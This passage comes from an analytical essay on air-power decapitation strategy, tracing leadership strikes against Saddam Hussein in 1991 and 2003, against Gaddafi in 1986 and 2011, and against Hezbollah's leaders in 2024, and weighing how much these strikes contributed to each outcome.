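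Cohen's team concluded that the regime's ability to function was "neither paralyzed nor broken" when the ground offensive began. It thought the leadership probably could not have directed a long mobile offensive in real time. But most of the Iraqi army was in prepared positions with orders to stay there, and a small fraction of the original communications network was enough for that.

The U.S. Air Force's researchers argued that the strikes should not be judged by whether they killed Saddam or completely isolated him. By that standard, they wrote, the attacks on two supposedly vital target groups would count as a complete failure in one of the most successful campaigns in history, which they found paradoxical. They preferred to ask how far the strikes had disrupted the government, but said they could not tell without Iraqi evidence. Their argument is only partly convincing. It is reasonable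 to give the bombers credit for any disruption, but if something else won the war, the failure of these strikes would not be paradoxical.

The last aim was Saddam's overthrow. Planners had hoped that bombing the secret police, silencing the radio and cutting off the electricity would loosen his hold on the country, but nobody overthrew him during the bombing. In March 1991, after the army's defeat in Kuwait, Shiites in the south and Kurds in the north rose against him. At the height of the uprisings, rebels held most of Iraq's provinces, and Western reporters noticed ordinary Iraqis criticising Saddam openly for the first time in years. The regime then crushed both revolts with the troops it had left.

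This is the hardest test the regime's command system faced. To survive, Saddam had to find loyal units, move them across a damaged country and use them at opposite ends of it within weeks. Any lasting damage the strikes had done to his control ought to have shown here. A defender of the strikes can fairly answer that the Iraqis had time to repair their telephones after the bombing stopped. But that pause does less to explain why fear of the regime and loyalty to it, which the strikes were also meant to damage, held well enough to keep Saddam in power.

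The revolts followed a crushing military defeat and the return of beaten soldiers, both of which would have shaken the regime even if Baghdad had not been bombed, so they are hard to attribute to the leadership strikes. The strikes may even have hindered a coup, because they cut the plotters' telephones as well as Saddam's and kept him on the move.

### What won the war

Warden and Deptula hold that the strikes badly degraded Iraqi command, and that the coalition made too few of them or stopped too early. They can point out that only 2% of the effort forced a dictatorship to work from back-up sites and govern partly by courier. The restrictions after Al Firdos also made the planners drop a new push against leadership targets that they had begun only days before. The Mitchell Institute (2021), where Deptula is dean, published a retrospective contrasting the strategy of 1991 with the wars of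 attrition and occupation that followed in Afghanistan and Iraq. Donald Rice, the Air Force secretary during the war, claimed that "air power technology caught up with air power theory" (quoted by the Project on Defense Alternatives). Cohen thought it was probably too soon to announce a new era of warfare without reservation.

Pape argues that in the same war, attacks on the army succeeded and decapitation failed. The coalition's aircraft made it impossible for Iraq to hold Kuwait, whatever its leaders wanted, and he thinks this defeated Saddam's strategy. Hosmer (2001), in *Operations Against Enemy Leaders*, a study for the research organisation RAND, supports part of this view from a wider set of cases. He found that direct attacks on leaders had no significant value for coercion or deterrence, while invasions did more to change what governments did.

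The condition of the Iraqi army supports Pape's argument. The U.S. Air Force's survey team found that air attacks had left Iraq's heavy divisions essentially paralysed or demoralised before the ground offensive reached them. Lost equipment was not the main reason. The surviving force still had about a third of the tanks and armoured carriers that Iraq had sent to the theatre (2,254 of 6,555), and the advancing troops found many intact vehicles empty. Soldiers had learned that tanks attracted bombs, and when attack helicopters fired at the first tank in a column, the crews of the others began to abandon them.

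An army can fail to move because it receives no orders or because moving is too dangerous. Both look like paralysis from outside, but they need different kinds of attack. In Kuwait the order to withdraw arrived, and many units that tried to obey it fled without much of their equipment. The main obstacle seems to have been the aircraft overhead and the collapse of the soldiers' confidence. The coalition did produce strategic paralysis in 1991, but mostly by attacking Warden's outermost ring, which he considered the least rewarding.

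The leadership strikes may still have helped the coalition. Cohen's team attributed part of the army's disorganisation to attacks elsewhere in Iraq, and slower orders must have made it harder for commanders to react when the coalition's armour came round their western flank. Because the coalition attacked its different targets at the same time, nobody can tell how the war would have gone without the leadership strikes. The same problem makes it hard to judge the attacks on Germany's railways. But the ground forces' advance and the regime's survival are both easier to explain if the leadership strikes had a limited effect than if they were decisive.

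It is also unclear whether more strikes would have worked. The coalition made more than four strikes for each of the roughly 190 leadership and communications targets on the final lists, but it did not know where all the cables ran or where Saddam was, and each search turned up more places to bomb. An extra week of bombing would have helped only if the planners could find working links faster than the Iraqis could repair or replace them. They might have managed it, but nothing in the first four weeks suggested that they were close.

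After the war, the method had a better reputation inside the US Air Force than these results would suggest. Davis writes in *THE USAF IN THE PERSIAN GULF WAR* that the campaign became the template for American air operations over Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan, and that Warden's emphasis on leadership targets strongly influenced the officers who planned the Balkan campaigns. When the United States went to war with Iraq again in 2003, this time it openly tried to kill Saddam.

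## The hunt for Saddam Hussein from the air in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove Saddam, and American officers hoped to kill him with a bomb first. The Los Angeles Times' *Hitting Hussein* reported that military officials had been saying a direct hit on him could end the war quickly. Stout (2014) writes in *(W)Archives* that the plan was for ground forces to go in before the air campaign, but a tip about Saddam's whereabouts reversed the order.

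### Dora Farms

The tip came from Iraqi agents whom the CIA had code-named ROCKSTAR. The journalist Bob Woodward describes one report from a member of Saddam's security service who helped run his communications. This man had heard from another agent, who had gone to Dora Farms, an estate on the edge of Baghdad, and noticed a large security detail stocking food. CIA officers on a mountain took the agents' calls in Arabic and radioed the information to a base camp, which sent reports to headquarters in Virginia. This second-hand report did not include a sighting of Saddam.

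At about 1:30 a.m. on 20 March, planners in Saudi Arabia chose two F-117 stealth aircraft for the strike. Dawn was four hours away, and the F-117 had always flown combat missions at night. Preparing one for a mission could take six hours, and the flight from Qatar took more than two, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Baghdad Strikes* (2003). The crews cut the preparation short and reached Baghdad at sunrise. A gap in the clouds gave the pilots six seconds to identify the target, and they released their bombs at 5:36, according to the blog *Today in Manhunting History* (2012). This was just over four hours after planners chose the aircraft, and longer after the tip.

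The aircraft dropped four 2,000-pound bombs designed to penetrate a bunker, and about forty cruise missiles hit the rest of the estate. The attack killed one civilian and wounded fourteen, according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of its December 2003 report *Off Target*.

The Americans took weeks to discover that they had missed. A CIA source reported that rescuers had pulled a man resembling Saddam, blue in the face, from the rubble and given him oxygen. Saddam appeared on television within hours, but American officials said he could have recorded the speech in advance. At the end of March CIA officials were still convinced that he had been at the farm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). After Baghdad fell, Colonel Tim Madere searched the site. He found no bunker, and he told CBS News that nobody had found any bodies there.

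Saddam's personal secretary said that Saddam had not visited the farm since 1995. His account appears in the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US military study led by Kevin Woods and based on captured documents and interviews with Saddam's officials. The study also found that Saddam's security services avoided bunkers because building one attracted American attention. They hid him in ordinary houses, often in crowded districts or beside an embassy or a clinic. The planners had therefore chosen weapons designed for bunkers, which he no longer trusted.

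The attack also removed any doubt that the Americans were trying to kill Saddam, and he added to the precautions he already took against coups. A minister summoned to see him changed cars at secret meeting points and rode behind black curtains. Guards banned telephones, watches, calculators and pens from meetings.

### Mansour

After the attack on Dora, Saddam moved to a safe house in Mansour, a wealthy district of Baghdad, and spent much of the war in houses around there. On 7 April American intelligence learned that he and perhaps his sons, Uday and Qusay, were meeting in the district. The information reportedly came from an intercepted satellite phone call, and a human source confirmed it. Commanders sent a B-1B bomber that was already in the air, according to PBS (2003). It dropped four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on a house 45 minutes after the first report of the meeting.

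The bombs killed about eighteen civilians. A man who lived behind the crater told Human Rights Watch that he had seen no evidence of Saddam or any other official there. Major General Stanley McChrystal, a senior officer on the Joint Staff, admitted that all he had was "a hole in the ground" where he believed important targets had been. Vice President Dick Cheney said in May that witnesses had seen Saddam dug out of the rubble, unable to breathe. Human Rights Watch took this to refer to the Mansour strike, although it closely matches the mistaken report from Dora. The American government later said that Saddam had apparently survived, because several radio messages from him since the strike were probably authentic.

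The Americans had the right district, and Saddam was changing houses only every three to six hours by then, so a bomb that arrived in 45 minutes could have caught him if they had also had the right address. But a Defense Department official said that this speed left the planners no time to estimate adequately how many civilians the bombs might kill.

### Fifty strikes

American aircraft made fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and none killed its target. Human Rights Watch sent researchers to the sites of four of the strikes.

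| Date | Intended target | Place | Civilians killed | What happened to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Saddam | Dora Farms | 1 | Captured in December |
| 5 April | Ali Hassan al-Majid ("Chemical Ali"), commander in the south | Basra | 17 | Captured in August |
| 7 April | Saddam | Mansour | About 18 | Captured in December |
| 8 April | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | Karrada, Baghdad | 6 | Captured about a week later |

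Further attacks killed another 49 civilians in two towns. The researchers suspected that these attacks had also been aimed at leaders, but could not confirm it.

The weak point of the 2003 strikes was the information about where the targets were. Warden blamed the disappointments over Germany on bombs that missed, but that explanation does not work here, because nearly two-thirds of the bombs dropped in 2003 were precision weapons, compared with 8% in 1991. Many locations came from Thuraya satellite phones, which contain a GPS chip that American intelligence could track. According to the manufacturer, the position was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could be anywhere in a circle of about 31,400 square metres. By comparison, half of the bombs used at Mansour could be expected to land within 13 metres of their aiming point.

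Suppose, for illustration, that a bomb kills everyone within 20 metres and that the caller is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. A bomb that lands exactly at the centre then kills him with probability

(20/100)² = 0.04.

Four bombs, spread so that their effects do not overlap, raise this to 16%, and improving the bombs' aim cannot raise it further. Slate pointed out that no American commander would have dropped bombs on a residential area if they typically landed 100 metres off target. Dropping precise bombs on coordinates that could be 100 metres off had much the same effect, but the precise bombs gave planners a confidence that the old ones would not have.

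Even an exact position would have been weak evidence of where a leader was. A Thuraya phone needs a clear view of the sky, so the signal showed where somebody had stood outdoors, but not which house he then entered. An aide might also have been carrying the phone. Iraqi commanders knew the danger, and one division commander who owned a Thuraya was afraid to switch it on. The people most worth finding were probably the least likely to make calls, and Human Rights Watch thought it possible that some calls were decoys.

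A Pentagon official replied, according to VOA, that attacks on leaders can shorten a war if they kill the right people. That may be true, but these strikes never tested it. They continued through dozens of failures, apparently because planners had no reliable way to learn that they were failing. A senior American officer said that the system for assessing bomb damage could not keep up with the battlefield.

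### Was Iraqi command paralysed?

Woods's team had many Iraqi records and testimony from the generals, whereas Eliot Cohen's team had no Iraqi records when it tried to answer this question about 1991. Defeated generals have a motive to blame their dictator, and much of the story depends on one general, Raad Hamdani, whom it portrays favourably. But the Joint Center for Operational Analysis found that the documents and other interviews it had reviewed supported his account.

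Hamdani commanded the Republican Guard corps south of Baghdad, in the path of the main American attack. Even on 2 April, when the Americans were closing in on the capital, he needed permission from headquarters to move a brigade. Saddam feared a coup more than an invasion, so he discouraged his generals from talking to one another. Another corps commander had to send out scouts to find the friendly units on his flanks. At least five security agencies watched each general. Hamdani made sure that all the spies were in the room before he began a meeting, because any who missed it might report a secret gathering.

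All these rules existed before the bombing began, and they did a great deal of damage. By late March Hamdani had worked out that the Americans were coming up the west side of the Euphrates and through a gap near Karbala. Saddam thought the main attack would come across the western desert from Jordan. American special forces were active there, the Iraqis had lost observation posts near the border on the first day, and Russian officials had passed on intelligence that pointed the same way. On 2 April the defence minister, Sultan Hashim Ahmad, brought an order from Saddam to turn the army to face this imaginary force. Hamdani explained the mistake to Qusay in person, but the other generals sided with Saddam, and Qusay sent an armoured division the wrong way.

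Bombed telephone exchanges cannot explain that decision, because Hamdani delivered his warning face to face. The same fear of Saddam delayed the demolition of a vital bridge over the Euphrates. Hamdani had rigged it with explosives and told a colonel to destroy it on his own judgement as soon as the Americans approached. But Hamdani's chief of staff told the colonel to wait, because Saddam had forbidden the demolition and security men would kill Hamdani for it. The charges eventually damaged only one of the bridge's two spans, and American tanks crossed.

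The hunt from the air added to the confusion. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis judged that the leaders' precautions against bombing seriously weakened their control of the battle. The defence minister said on 2 April that Saddam could not meet anyone for two days, so Hamdani could not appeal to him. Towns in the south were losing contact with Baghdad, and when Saddam decided to pull his forces out of Najaf, his interior minister could not reach the regional commander. Hyder counts a leader who cannot command as decapitated, and by that definition the strikes partly succeeded.

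Better communications might not have helped, though. Local officials who could still reach Baghdad reported imaginary victories, and before one meeting in December Saddam's secretary told the generals not to mention any problems. The regime kept issuing orders until the last day, but often based them on false information. This was not quite strategic paralysis, because the regime was still directing its forces, though wrongly.

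A bomb that killed Saddam and his sons at Dora might therefore have strengthened Iraq's defence by freeing competent officers like Hamdani to use what they knew. It could also have led them to give up or to fight one another for power. Iraq's envoy at the United Nations claimed that the regime would outlast Saddam, but his post gave him little choice about saying so.

### Bombs and tanks

The Al-Nida armoured division gives some idea of how much Saddam's rules mattered, because its commander had freedoms that other generals lacked. He came from Tikrit, Saddam's home region, and he planned his own training, moved a brigade's garrison and telephoned other commanders during the war. His division was also among the best equipped in the country. It never fought American ground troops, yet it fell from 13,000 men to about 1,000, mostly through desertion, and it brought about fifty of its more than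 500 armoured vehicles back across the river to Baghdad. Aircraft had dropped leaflets threatening attacks and then carried them out, and the commander said that soldiers who saw both believed the message.

Air attack could thus break up a division even when its commander was free to act, much as it had driven crews from their tanks in Kuwait in 1991. *Gulf War II*, published by the Air Force Association, which lobbies for air power, credits the Air Force with the leading role in the victory, and this is a reasonable claim about the defeat of the Iraqi army. But those attacks were on soldiers, who belong to Warden's outermost ring.

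The ground advance made the bombing more effective. Hamdani found that dispersed units in prepared positions were fairly safe as long as they did not move. Once American columns threatened Baghdad, he had to move them, and aircraft found them on the roads. On the night of 2 April he led a counterattack towards the lost bridge, and by dawn aircraft and armour had destroyed all the tanks in the attacking force.

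Only the ground forces could remove the regime. Saddam stayed in office through more than two weeks of bombing. According to his deputy Tariq Aziz, it was on 6 April that he seemed to accept that the end was near. American troops already held Baghdad's airport by then, and the city fell on 9 April.

### After the regime fell

Ground troops, not aircraft, eventually found Saddam and his sons. Soldiers killed Uday and Qusay in a house in Mosul in July 2003, after an informant revealed where they were. On 13 December, after months of questioning relatives and former bodyguards, soldiers pulled Saddam out of a covered hole at a farm near Tikrit.

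Saddam's state no longer existed, but the bombing had not destroyed it. Iraqi clerks were still issuing an order to raise soldiers' travel allowances when American tanks were parked outside his palace. Looters stripped the ministries in April, and in May the occupation authority under the American official Paul Bremer issued two decrees. Order Number 1 expelled the four highest ranks of the Ba'ath party from public employment, and removed ordinary members from the top three layers of management in ministries, hospitals and universities. Order Number 2, issued a week later, dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services, which put several hundred thousand men with military training out of work.

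An insurgency grew that summer. Woods's team found no national plan for a guerrilla war, which suggests that Saddam had not organised it in advance. But the regime had left behind much of what insurgents needed. It had armed local militias against a revolt, and foreign volunteers had begun to arrive in March. American losses fell for a few weeks after Saddam's capture, but in April 2004 American troops were fighting both Sunni insurgents in Falluja and a Shiite militia in the south. More American troops died in 2004 than in 2003.

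The career of Sultan Hashim suggests that removing Iraq's command structure also removed the means of ending the war. In March 1991 he met Schwarzkopf in a tent at Safwan and accepted ceasefire terms on Iraq's behalf, and his army obeyed them. In 2003 he was defence minister, but nobody surrendered for Iraq, and the army no longer existed by the time he gave himself up in September.

Bremer argued that the army had already dissolved itself, and the fate of the Al-Nida division partly supports him. But soldiers who had gone home could have come back for their pay, and their officers still knew where to find them. The decree gave up the chance to recall them. It is less certain what a recalled army could have achieved. Its generals could at best have ended part of the war, because they had no authority over the foreign jihadists or the Shiite militias. Bringing back Saddam's officers might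 also have driven more Shiites and Kurds to fight.

Much of the Sunni insurgency later ended by agreement. From late 2006, American officers made deals with tribal sheikhs and former insurgents in western Iraq, who turned their men against the jihadists. The extra American troops who arrived in 2007 also helped to reduce the violence. The deals depended on local leaders whose followers would obey them, and the Americans had to find those leaders one district at a time.

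## Air strikes on Muammar Gaddafi in 1986 and 2011

Warden's favourite example of a leader giving way under attack was Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled Libya from 1969 to 2011. Western aircraft bombed places where he lived or worked in 1986 and again in 2011. He survived the first campaign, an American raid that lasted minutes. The second lasted seven months and ended with his death, so at first it looks like a success for decapitation from the air.

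### The raid of April 1986

On 5 April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. President Ronald Reagan blamed Libya and ordered Operation El Dorado Canyon, an attack on five targets in Tripoli and Benghazi on the night of 14 April. He wanted to punish Gaddafi, disrupt Libyan terrorism and dissuade him from sponsoring more, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *America's First Strike Against Terrorism*.

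One target was the Bab al-Aziziya barracks in Tripoli, which housed an intelligence command centre and one of Gaddafi's five residences. Accounts differ on whether the Americans meant to kill him. Boyne (1999), in *El Dorado Canyon*, writes that the target included the command centre but not the residence. Hosmer found that planners had chosen the residence over the objections of Secretary of State George Shultz, who warned that the strikes "wouldn't get him" and would look like a failed attempt to kill Gaddafi. According to Defense Media Network, officials put the barracks on the target list, took it off and restored it, and some airmen believed their job was to kill Gaddafi.

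An American executive order forbids government employees to take part in assassination but does not define the word. Hosmer found that in practice the order restrained the CIA's secret plots but left the armed forces free to bomb buildings where a leader might be. Officials then described the buildings as the target. In his report to Congress, reproduced by the Reiss Center on Law and Security, Reagan called the 1986 raid a pre-emptive act of self-defence.

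The Air Force wing that flew the Tripoli mission, based at Lakenheath in England, had planned to send four to six F-111 bombers against a single target. About a day before take-off, the plan grew to eighteen bombers and three targets, with nine aircraft assigned to the barracks, according to an airman's account in Air & Space Magazine's *Above & Beyond*. The wing's commander thought nine were too many, because the later ones would arrive when the defences were fully alert. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their territory, so crews whose usual missions took about two hours had to fly 6,400 miles in thirteen. The long flight strained the aiming equipment, and the rules required a crew to abort if any critical system failed, even in the last seconds of a bombing run.

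Only two of the nine aircraft bombed the barracks. Of the eighteen F-111s sent to Tripoli, Boyne counts four that hit their targets, seven that missed, six that aborted and one that the Libyans probably shot down, killing both crewmen. USAFE's *Historical highlight*, an anniversary account by the US Air Force's European command, also reports that eleven aircraft dropped bombs but claims that they destroyed every assigned target. That claim is hard to reconcile with Boyne's seven misses, and Gaddafi was still using the compound in 2011.

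The bombs damaged Gaddafi's house, and debris reportedly injured his shoulder. He may have survived only because seven bombers failed to attack. He may also have been warned. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Hitting Qaddafi*, an unsigned and therefore weak source, the Maltese alerted Tripoli about thirty minutes before the strike, and in 2008 Libya's foreign minister said that Italy had given notice too. Half an hour would have given Gaddafi enough time to leave the building, though little time to prepare the city's defences.

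### Whether the raid changed his conduct

Gaddafi disappeared for a day and then appeared on television, visibly shaken. Boyne and USAFE claim that Libyan-sponsored terrorism fell afterwards. But within days of the raid, kidnappers in Lebanon killed an American and two British hostages, reportedly at Libya's request, and before the end of the year Libya had shipped many tons of weapons to the Irish Republican Army. On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. A Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, in 2001. Some people still doubt his guilt, but in 2003 Libya formally accepted responsibility for its officials' actions.

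The number of attacks may have fallen because Libya turned to fewer, deadlier bombings that were harder to trace. Lockerbie killed as many people as ninety attacks like the one in Berlin. Boyne judges the raid by the number of anti-American incidents in the following months, but counting deaths up to the end of 1988 leads to a different verdict. It is equally hard to prove that the raid caused Lockerbie, because although revenge is an obvious motive, Libya was already sponsoring attacks on Americans before April 1986.

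Hosmer points out that analysts have to infer a leader's fear from his later actions unless someone close to him testifies to it. Gaddafi's actions in the two and a half years after the 1986 raid are poor evidence for Warden's claim. His clearest concessions came much later, when he handed over the Lockerbie suspects in 1999 and gave up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes in 2003. By then Libya had endured years of United Nations sanctions and the United States had just invaded Iraq, so the raid is an unlikely cause. A defender of decapitation could answer that the raid was a near miss and that a hit would have worked, though Pape distrusts this excuse.

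The raid did have one lasting, unplanned effect: Gaddafi let his air force decay. He blamed it for failing to protect the country and came to distrust it, according to a former fighter pilot interviewed in Mueller's *Precision and Purpose* (2015), a RAND study of the 2011 war. When Libyans rose against him in February 2011, Gaddafi gave a defiant speech in front of the bombed house, which he had kept as a monument. But many of his air force officers joined the revolt, and pilots from a base in Benghazi flew about forty missions against his troops before any foreign aircraft arrived.

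### NATO's campaign in 2011

By mid-March 2011 Gaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, the centre of the rebellion. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised member states to protect Libyan civilians by force, but ruled out a foreign occupation. On 19 March French aircraft, alongside American and British forces, struck Gaddafi's columns outside the city. NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March.

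Some Western leaders hoped that Gaddafi's support would collapse after the first strikes. It soon became clear that it would not, and the campaign went on until 31 October. NATO finally counted about 26,500 sorties (flights by single aircraft). Some 9,700 of these were strike sorties, about 45 a day over a country three times the size of France, and not all of them dropped bombs. Few allies sent aircraft, but the main constraint was a shortage of reconnaissance and of specialists who could use it to identify targets.

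The allies decided that Gaddafi's forces were legitimate targets anywhere in Libya as long as some of them were attacking civilians. NATO therefore attacked command-and-control sites in and around Tripoli as well as the troops at the front, which raised the question of whether Gaddafi himself was a target. In March Britain's defence secretary suggested that he could be, but the head of the British armed forces said "absolutely not". President Barack Obama had called for Gaddafi to go, but then said that regime change was not an aim of the military operation.

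On 30 April NATO bombed a house in Tripoli. Libyan officials said the bombs had killed Gaddafi's son Saif al-Arab and three of Gaddafi's grandchildren, and that Gaddafi had been in the house but escaped unhurt. Charles Bouchard, the Canadian general commanding the operation, replied that NATO had hit a command-and-control building and did not target individuals. In June, however, the American congressman Mike Turner said that Samuel Locklear, the American admiral above Bouchard, had told him NATO interpreted its mandate as permission to remove Gaddafi's chain of command, including Gaddafi himself.

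The reasoning that Turner attributed to Locklear makes sense in a regime like Gaddafi's. Gaddafi ran the war through his sons and a few loyal officers, so any house he slept in might also be a headquarters. But this made "command and control" such a broad label that outsiders could not tell from it whether NATO was targeting him. He survived, and his regime held the capital for almost four more months.

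The strikes on command weakened Gaddafi's army but did not paralyse it. A rebel commander in Misrata, a besieged port east of Tripoli, told the RAND researchers that the strikes had kept Gaddafi from massing his forces and concentrating his fire on the city. By May he could no longer launch a major offensive. But his men kept shelling Misrata and holding their lines in the east. They moved an air defence headquarters from one civilian building to another, including a hotel, and drove the same kinds of armed pickup trucks as the rebels. One rebel planner noticed that their artillery fired in bursts of thirty to forty minutes, apparently when no NATO aircraft were near.

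Gaddafi had little reason to give in. The rebels refused to negotiate until he left, and once the International Criminal Court had indicted him, fewer countries could offer him exile. Mueller doubts that harsher bombing would have changed Gaddafi's mind. Warden expected a frightened leader to make concessions, but if Gaddafi had made the one his enemies demanded, he might have been imprisoned or killed.

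In late July the rebels lost their own military chief, Abdel Fatah Younis, a former minister of Gaddafi's. Gunmen murdered him in Benghazi, apparently in a feud within the rebel camp. Western officials feared that the rebellion would collapse, but less than four weeks later the rebels were in Tripoli. The forces that advanced on the capital came mainly from the west, where they had their own commanders and did not need daily orders from Benghazi.

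### The fall of Tripoli and the convoy at Sirte

The western advance depended on help on the ground. France reportedly parachuted weapons to fighters in the Nafusa Mountains in June, and Qatar, Britain and others sent trainers and advisers, who could also check the rebels' targets and pass them to NATO. One commander said that after advisers reached the mountains, NATO began hitting 80 to 90% of the targets his side identified. On 15 August the mountain fighters entered Zawiya, half an hour's drive from Tripoli. Five days later they advanced on the capital, where defections by parts of the regime had been arranged over months. Within days they overran Bab al-Aziziya, but Gaddafi had fled.

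Gaddafi went to Sirte, on the coast. The rebels besieging the town guessed correctly which district he was hiding in, and aircraft bombed it day and night without killing him. On 20 October he tried to break out in a convoy, which a French fighter jet and an American Predator drone attacked. NATO later said it had not known he was in the convoy. Gaddafi took cover in a drainpipe, where rebels caught him. They beat him on camera, and he died soon afterwards. The new authorities claimed he had died in crossfire, but few outsiders believed them.

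Gaddafi lost his capital two months before he died, so the airmen did not bring down his regime by decapitating it. Aircraft stopped him only after a siege had driven him onto an open road, and the airmen did not know whom they had hit. His last defenders stopped fighting at about the time of his death, but the rebels were taking Sirte that same day, so it is impossible to say how much his death influenced them.

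Mueller calls the outcome a victory "through (not by) airpower". He credits NATO with saving Benghazi and then destroying enough tanks and artillery for inexperienced rebels to win. He thinks prominent defectors mostly left Gaddafi because they expected him to lose or out of conscience, and seldom because they feared an imminent strike. As in Iraq, the most useful strikes were against the army. The coalition lost no one in combat and spent only a few billion dollars, which explains why the campaign appealed to governments as a model. But the rebels needed the months of bombing to learn how to fight, and bombing could not occupy Tripoli for them.

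Libya was also an unusually favourable place to try decapitation. Gaddafi had kept the regular army short of resources because he feared a coup, and he gave command of several of his best units to his sons and the rest to devoted supporters. No institution was ready to replace him. If a bomb had killed him in April, the regime might have broken up at once, or one of his sons might have taken over and fought on. Even a quick collapse would have been weak evidence that decapitation works in countries with strong ministries and an agreed line of succession.

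### Libya without Gaddafi

Libya's lack of institutions had made Gaddafi hard to replace, and it also left the country difficult to govern after him. The rebels had fought as local forces, and those of Benghazi, Misrata and the western mountains distrusted one another. Their foreign helpers were also divided, since the Qataris and Emiratis ran separate operations rooms in Benghazi that reportedly did not share information. When the militias converged on Tripoli in August 2011, several seized important sites and kept them long after the war.

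Libyans elected a congress in 2012, but it never gained control of the militias. In 2013, while armed men were besieging ministries, the congress barred many of Gaddafi's former officials from public office, including some who had joined the revolt. The measure resembled Bremer's purge of the Ba'ath party in Iraq. In 2014 a disputed election and a battle for Tripoli left the country with two rival parliaments and governments. Islamic State held Sirte for more than a year. In 2019 Khalifa Haftar, the general who dominated the east, began an attack on Tripoli that failed after fourteen months.

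The air campaign does not explain all of this. Gaddafi had spent four decades weakening the state, and a civil war was under way before NATO intervened. Mueller argues that a foreign army would probably have left Libya's politics worse off by taking the victory away from Libyans. But in *Was the Air War in Libya a Victory?* (2015), he warns that leaders who want easy solutions from the air are prone to "excessive optimism about what military victory alone will accomplish".

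A ceasefire in 2020 led to a unity government in 2021, but the national elections planned for that December did not take place. In 2022 the eastern parliament appointed a rival prime minister, Fathi Bashagha, and Libya again had two governments. Bashagha, a former air force pilot, had been the main contact between NATO and the rebels in Misrata in 2011.

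## Israel's killing of Hezbollah's leaders since 2024

Hezbollah, the Shiite party and armed group that Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded in Lebanon in 1982, had governing councils and an heir apparent, whereas Gaddafi left no institution that could replace him. It had also lost a leader before, when an Israeli helicopter killed Abbas al-Musawi on 16 February 1992, according to Chatham House's *Hezbollah faces an uncertain future after the assassination of Hassan Nasrallah* (2024). Within days Hezbollah chose Hassan Nasrallah to succeed him. A month after the killing, a bomb destroyed Israel's embassy in Buenos Aires, an attack that Israel blames on Hezbollah.

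Under Nasrallah the group grew much stronger. Israel ended its occupation of southern Lebanon in 2000 and failed to win a 34-day war against Hezbollah in 2006. By 2024 Hezbollah was the most heavily armed non-state force in the world, according to The Iran Primer's *Hezbollah's Losses*. Musawi's death did not cause all this, since Iran kept supplying weapons and people kept joining because of the occupation. But Israel had removed one man and left his organisation, his sponsor and his followers' grievance in place. In 2024 Israel attacked much more of the organisation at once.

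### Ten days in September

The failure of 2006 led Israel's intelligence services to concentrate on Hezbollah. *As Hezbollah threat loomed, Israel built up its spy agencies*, by Goldman, Bergman and colleagues, reports that the services built new tools to intercept Hezbollah's phones and photographed its strongholds continuously from drones and a satellite. When Hezbollah realised that Israel had penetrated its mobile phones, it switched to pagers and hand-held radios. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, then supplied it with pagers containing explosives, apparently through a shell company in Budapest.

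Hezbollah had been firing at Israel since 8 October 2023, in support of Hamas in Gaza. For months Israel mostly killed field commanders in southern Lebanon. *September 2024 Special Issue* (2024), by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, counts at least 21 commanders killed before the last week of September 2024. On 30 July 2024 Israel also killed Fuad Shukr, the group's most senior military official, in Beirut.

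On 17 September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of the pagers, and the next day the radios. By the Lebanese government's count the explosions killed 42 people, at least 12 of them civilians. They injured more than 3,000, and an unnamed Hezbollah official said 1,500 fighters were out of action. On 20 September Israeli aircraft bombed a Beirut apartment building where Ibrahim Aqil was meeting commanders of the Radwan force, Hezbollah's elite infantry. The strike killed Aqil, about fifteen other commanders and many civilians.

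Israel began a much larger bombing campaign on 23 September, and over the next three days it killed the heads of the missile and drone units. On 27 September its aircraft dropped more than 80 bombs on an underground headquarters in Beirut, killing Nasrallah along with the commander of the southern front and an Iranian general. Several days later Israel bombed another bunker and killed Hashem Safieddine, Nasrallah's cousin and expected successor.

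Israel struck Hezbollah's communications, middle ranks and top leaders within about two weeks. This came closer to Warden's parallel attack than anything the Americans managed in Iraq, where they could not find Saddam or all of his communications cables. Israel's spies knew who the deputies were as well as the leaders, so success at one step made success at the next more likely. By early October, the unit that defended the eastern half of the border had lost its commander, two possible deputies and the next officer in line. Long War Journal's *The impact of Israeli operations on Hezbollah’s organizational structure* (2024) concluded that command of the unit had passed to the fifth in line at best.

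The attack was still slower than Warden wanted, and Israel did not fully control its timing. It set off the pagers six days after learning that Hezbollah was sending some of them to Iran for examination, according to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*. It then rushed to detonate the radios when Hezbollah discovered that these were compromised too. Nasrallah therefore had ten days to hide, but he held a meeting instead. According to L'Orient Today's *Nasrallah's assassination was the result of 'two decades of Israeli intelligence'*, even that day he did not believe that Israel would kill him. Losing the pagers may also have made meetings harder to avoid, because commanders had few other safe ways to talk.

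The Israeli military published its count of dead Hezbollah commanders at the ceasefire in November, and All Israel News reported it in *12,500 targets hit, Hezbollah’s leadership decimated* (2024). The news agency JNS reported another count, by Israel's Channel 12 and the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli research centre.

| Level of command | Israeli military | Channel 12 and INSS |
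|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership, including Nasrallah and Safieddine | 14 | Not given |
| Division | 4 | Not given |
| Brigade | 24 | At least 11 |
| Battalion | 27 | At least 37 |
| Company | 63 | At least 46 |
| Platoon | 22 | Not given |

Both counts are Israeli, and one lists more than twice as many brigade commanders killed as the other. Outsiders could not check the counts because Hezbollah had stopped announcing its dead. On either count, Israel had killed many of Hezbollah's mid-level commanders. It did less damage to the political side, where the members of parliament, the political bureau and the official who dealt with the Lebanese government had all survived into October.

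### Fighting without the leaders

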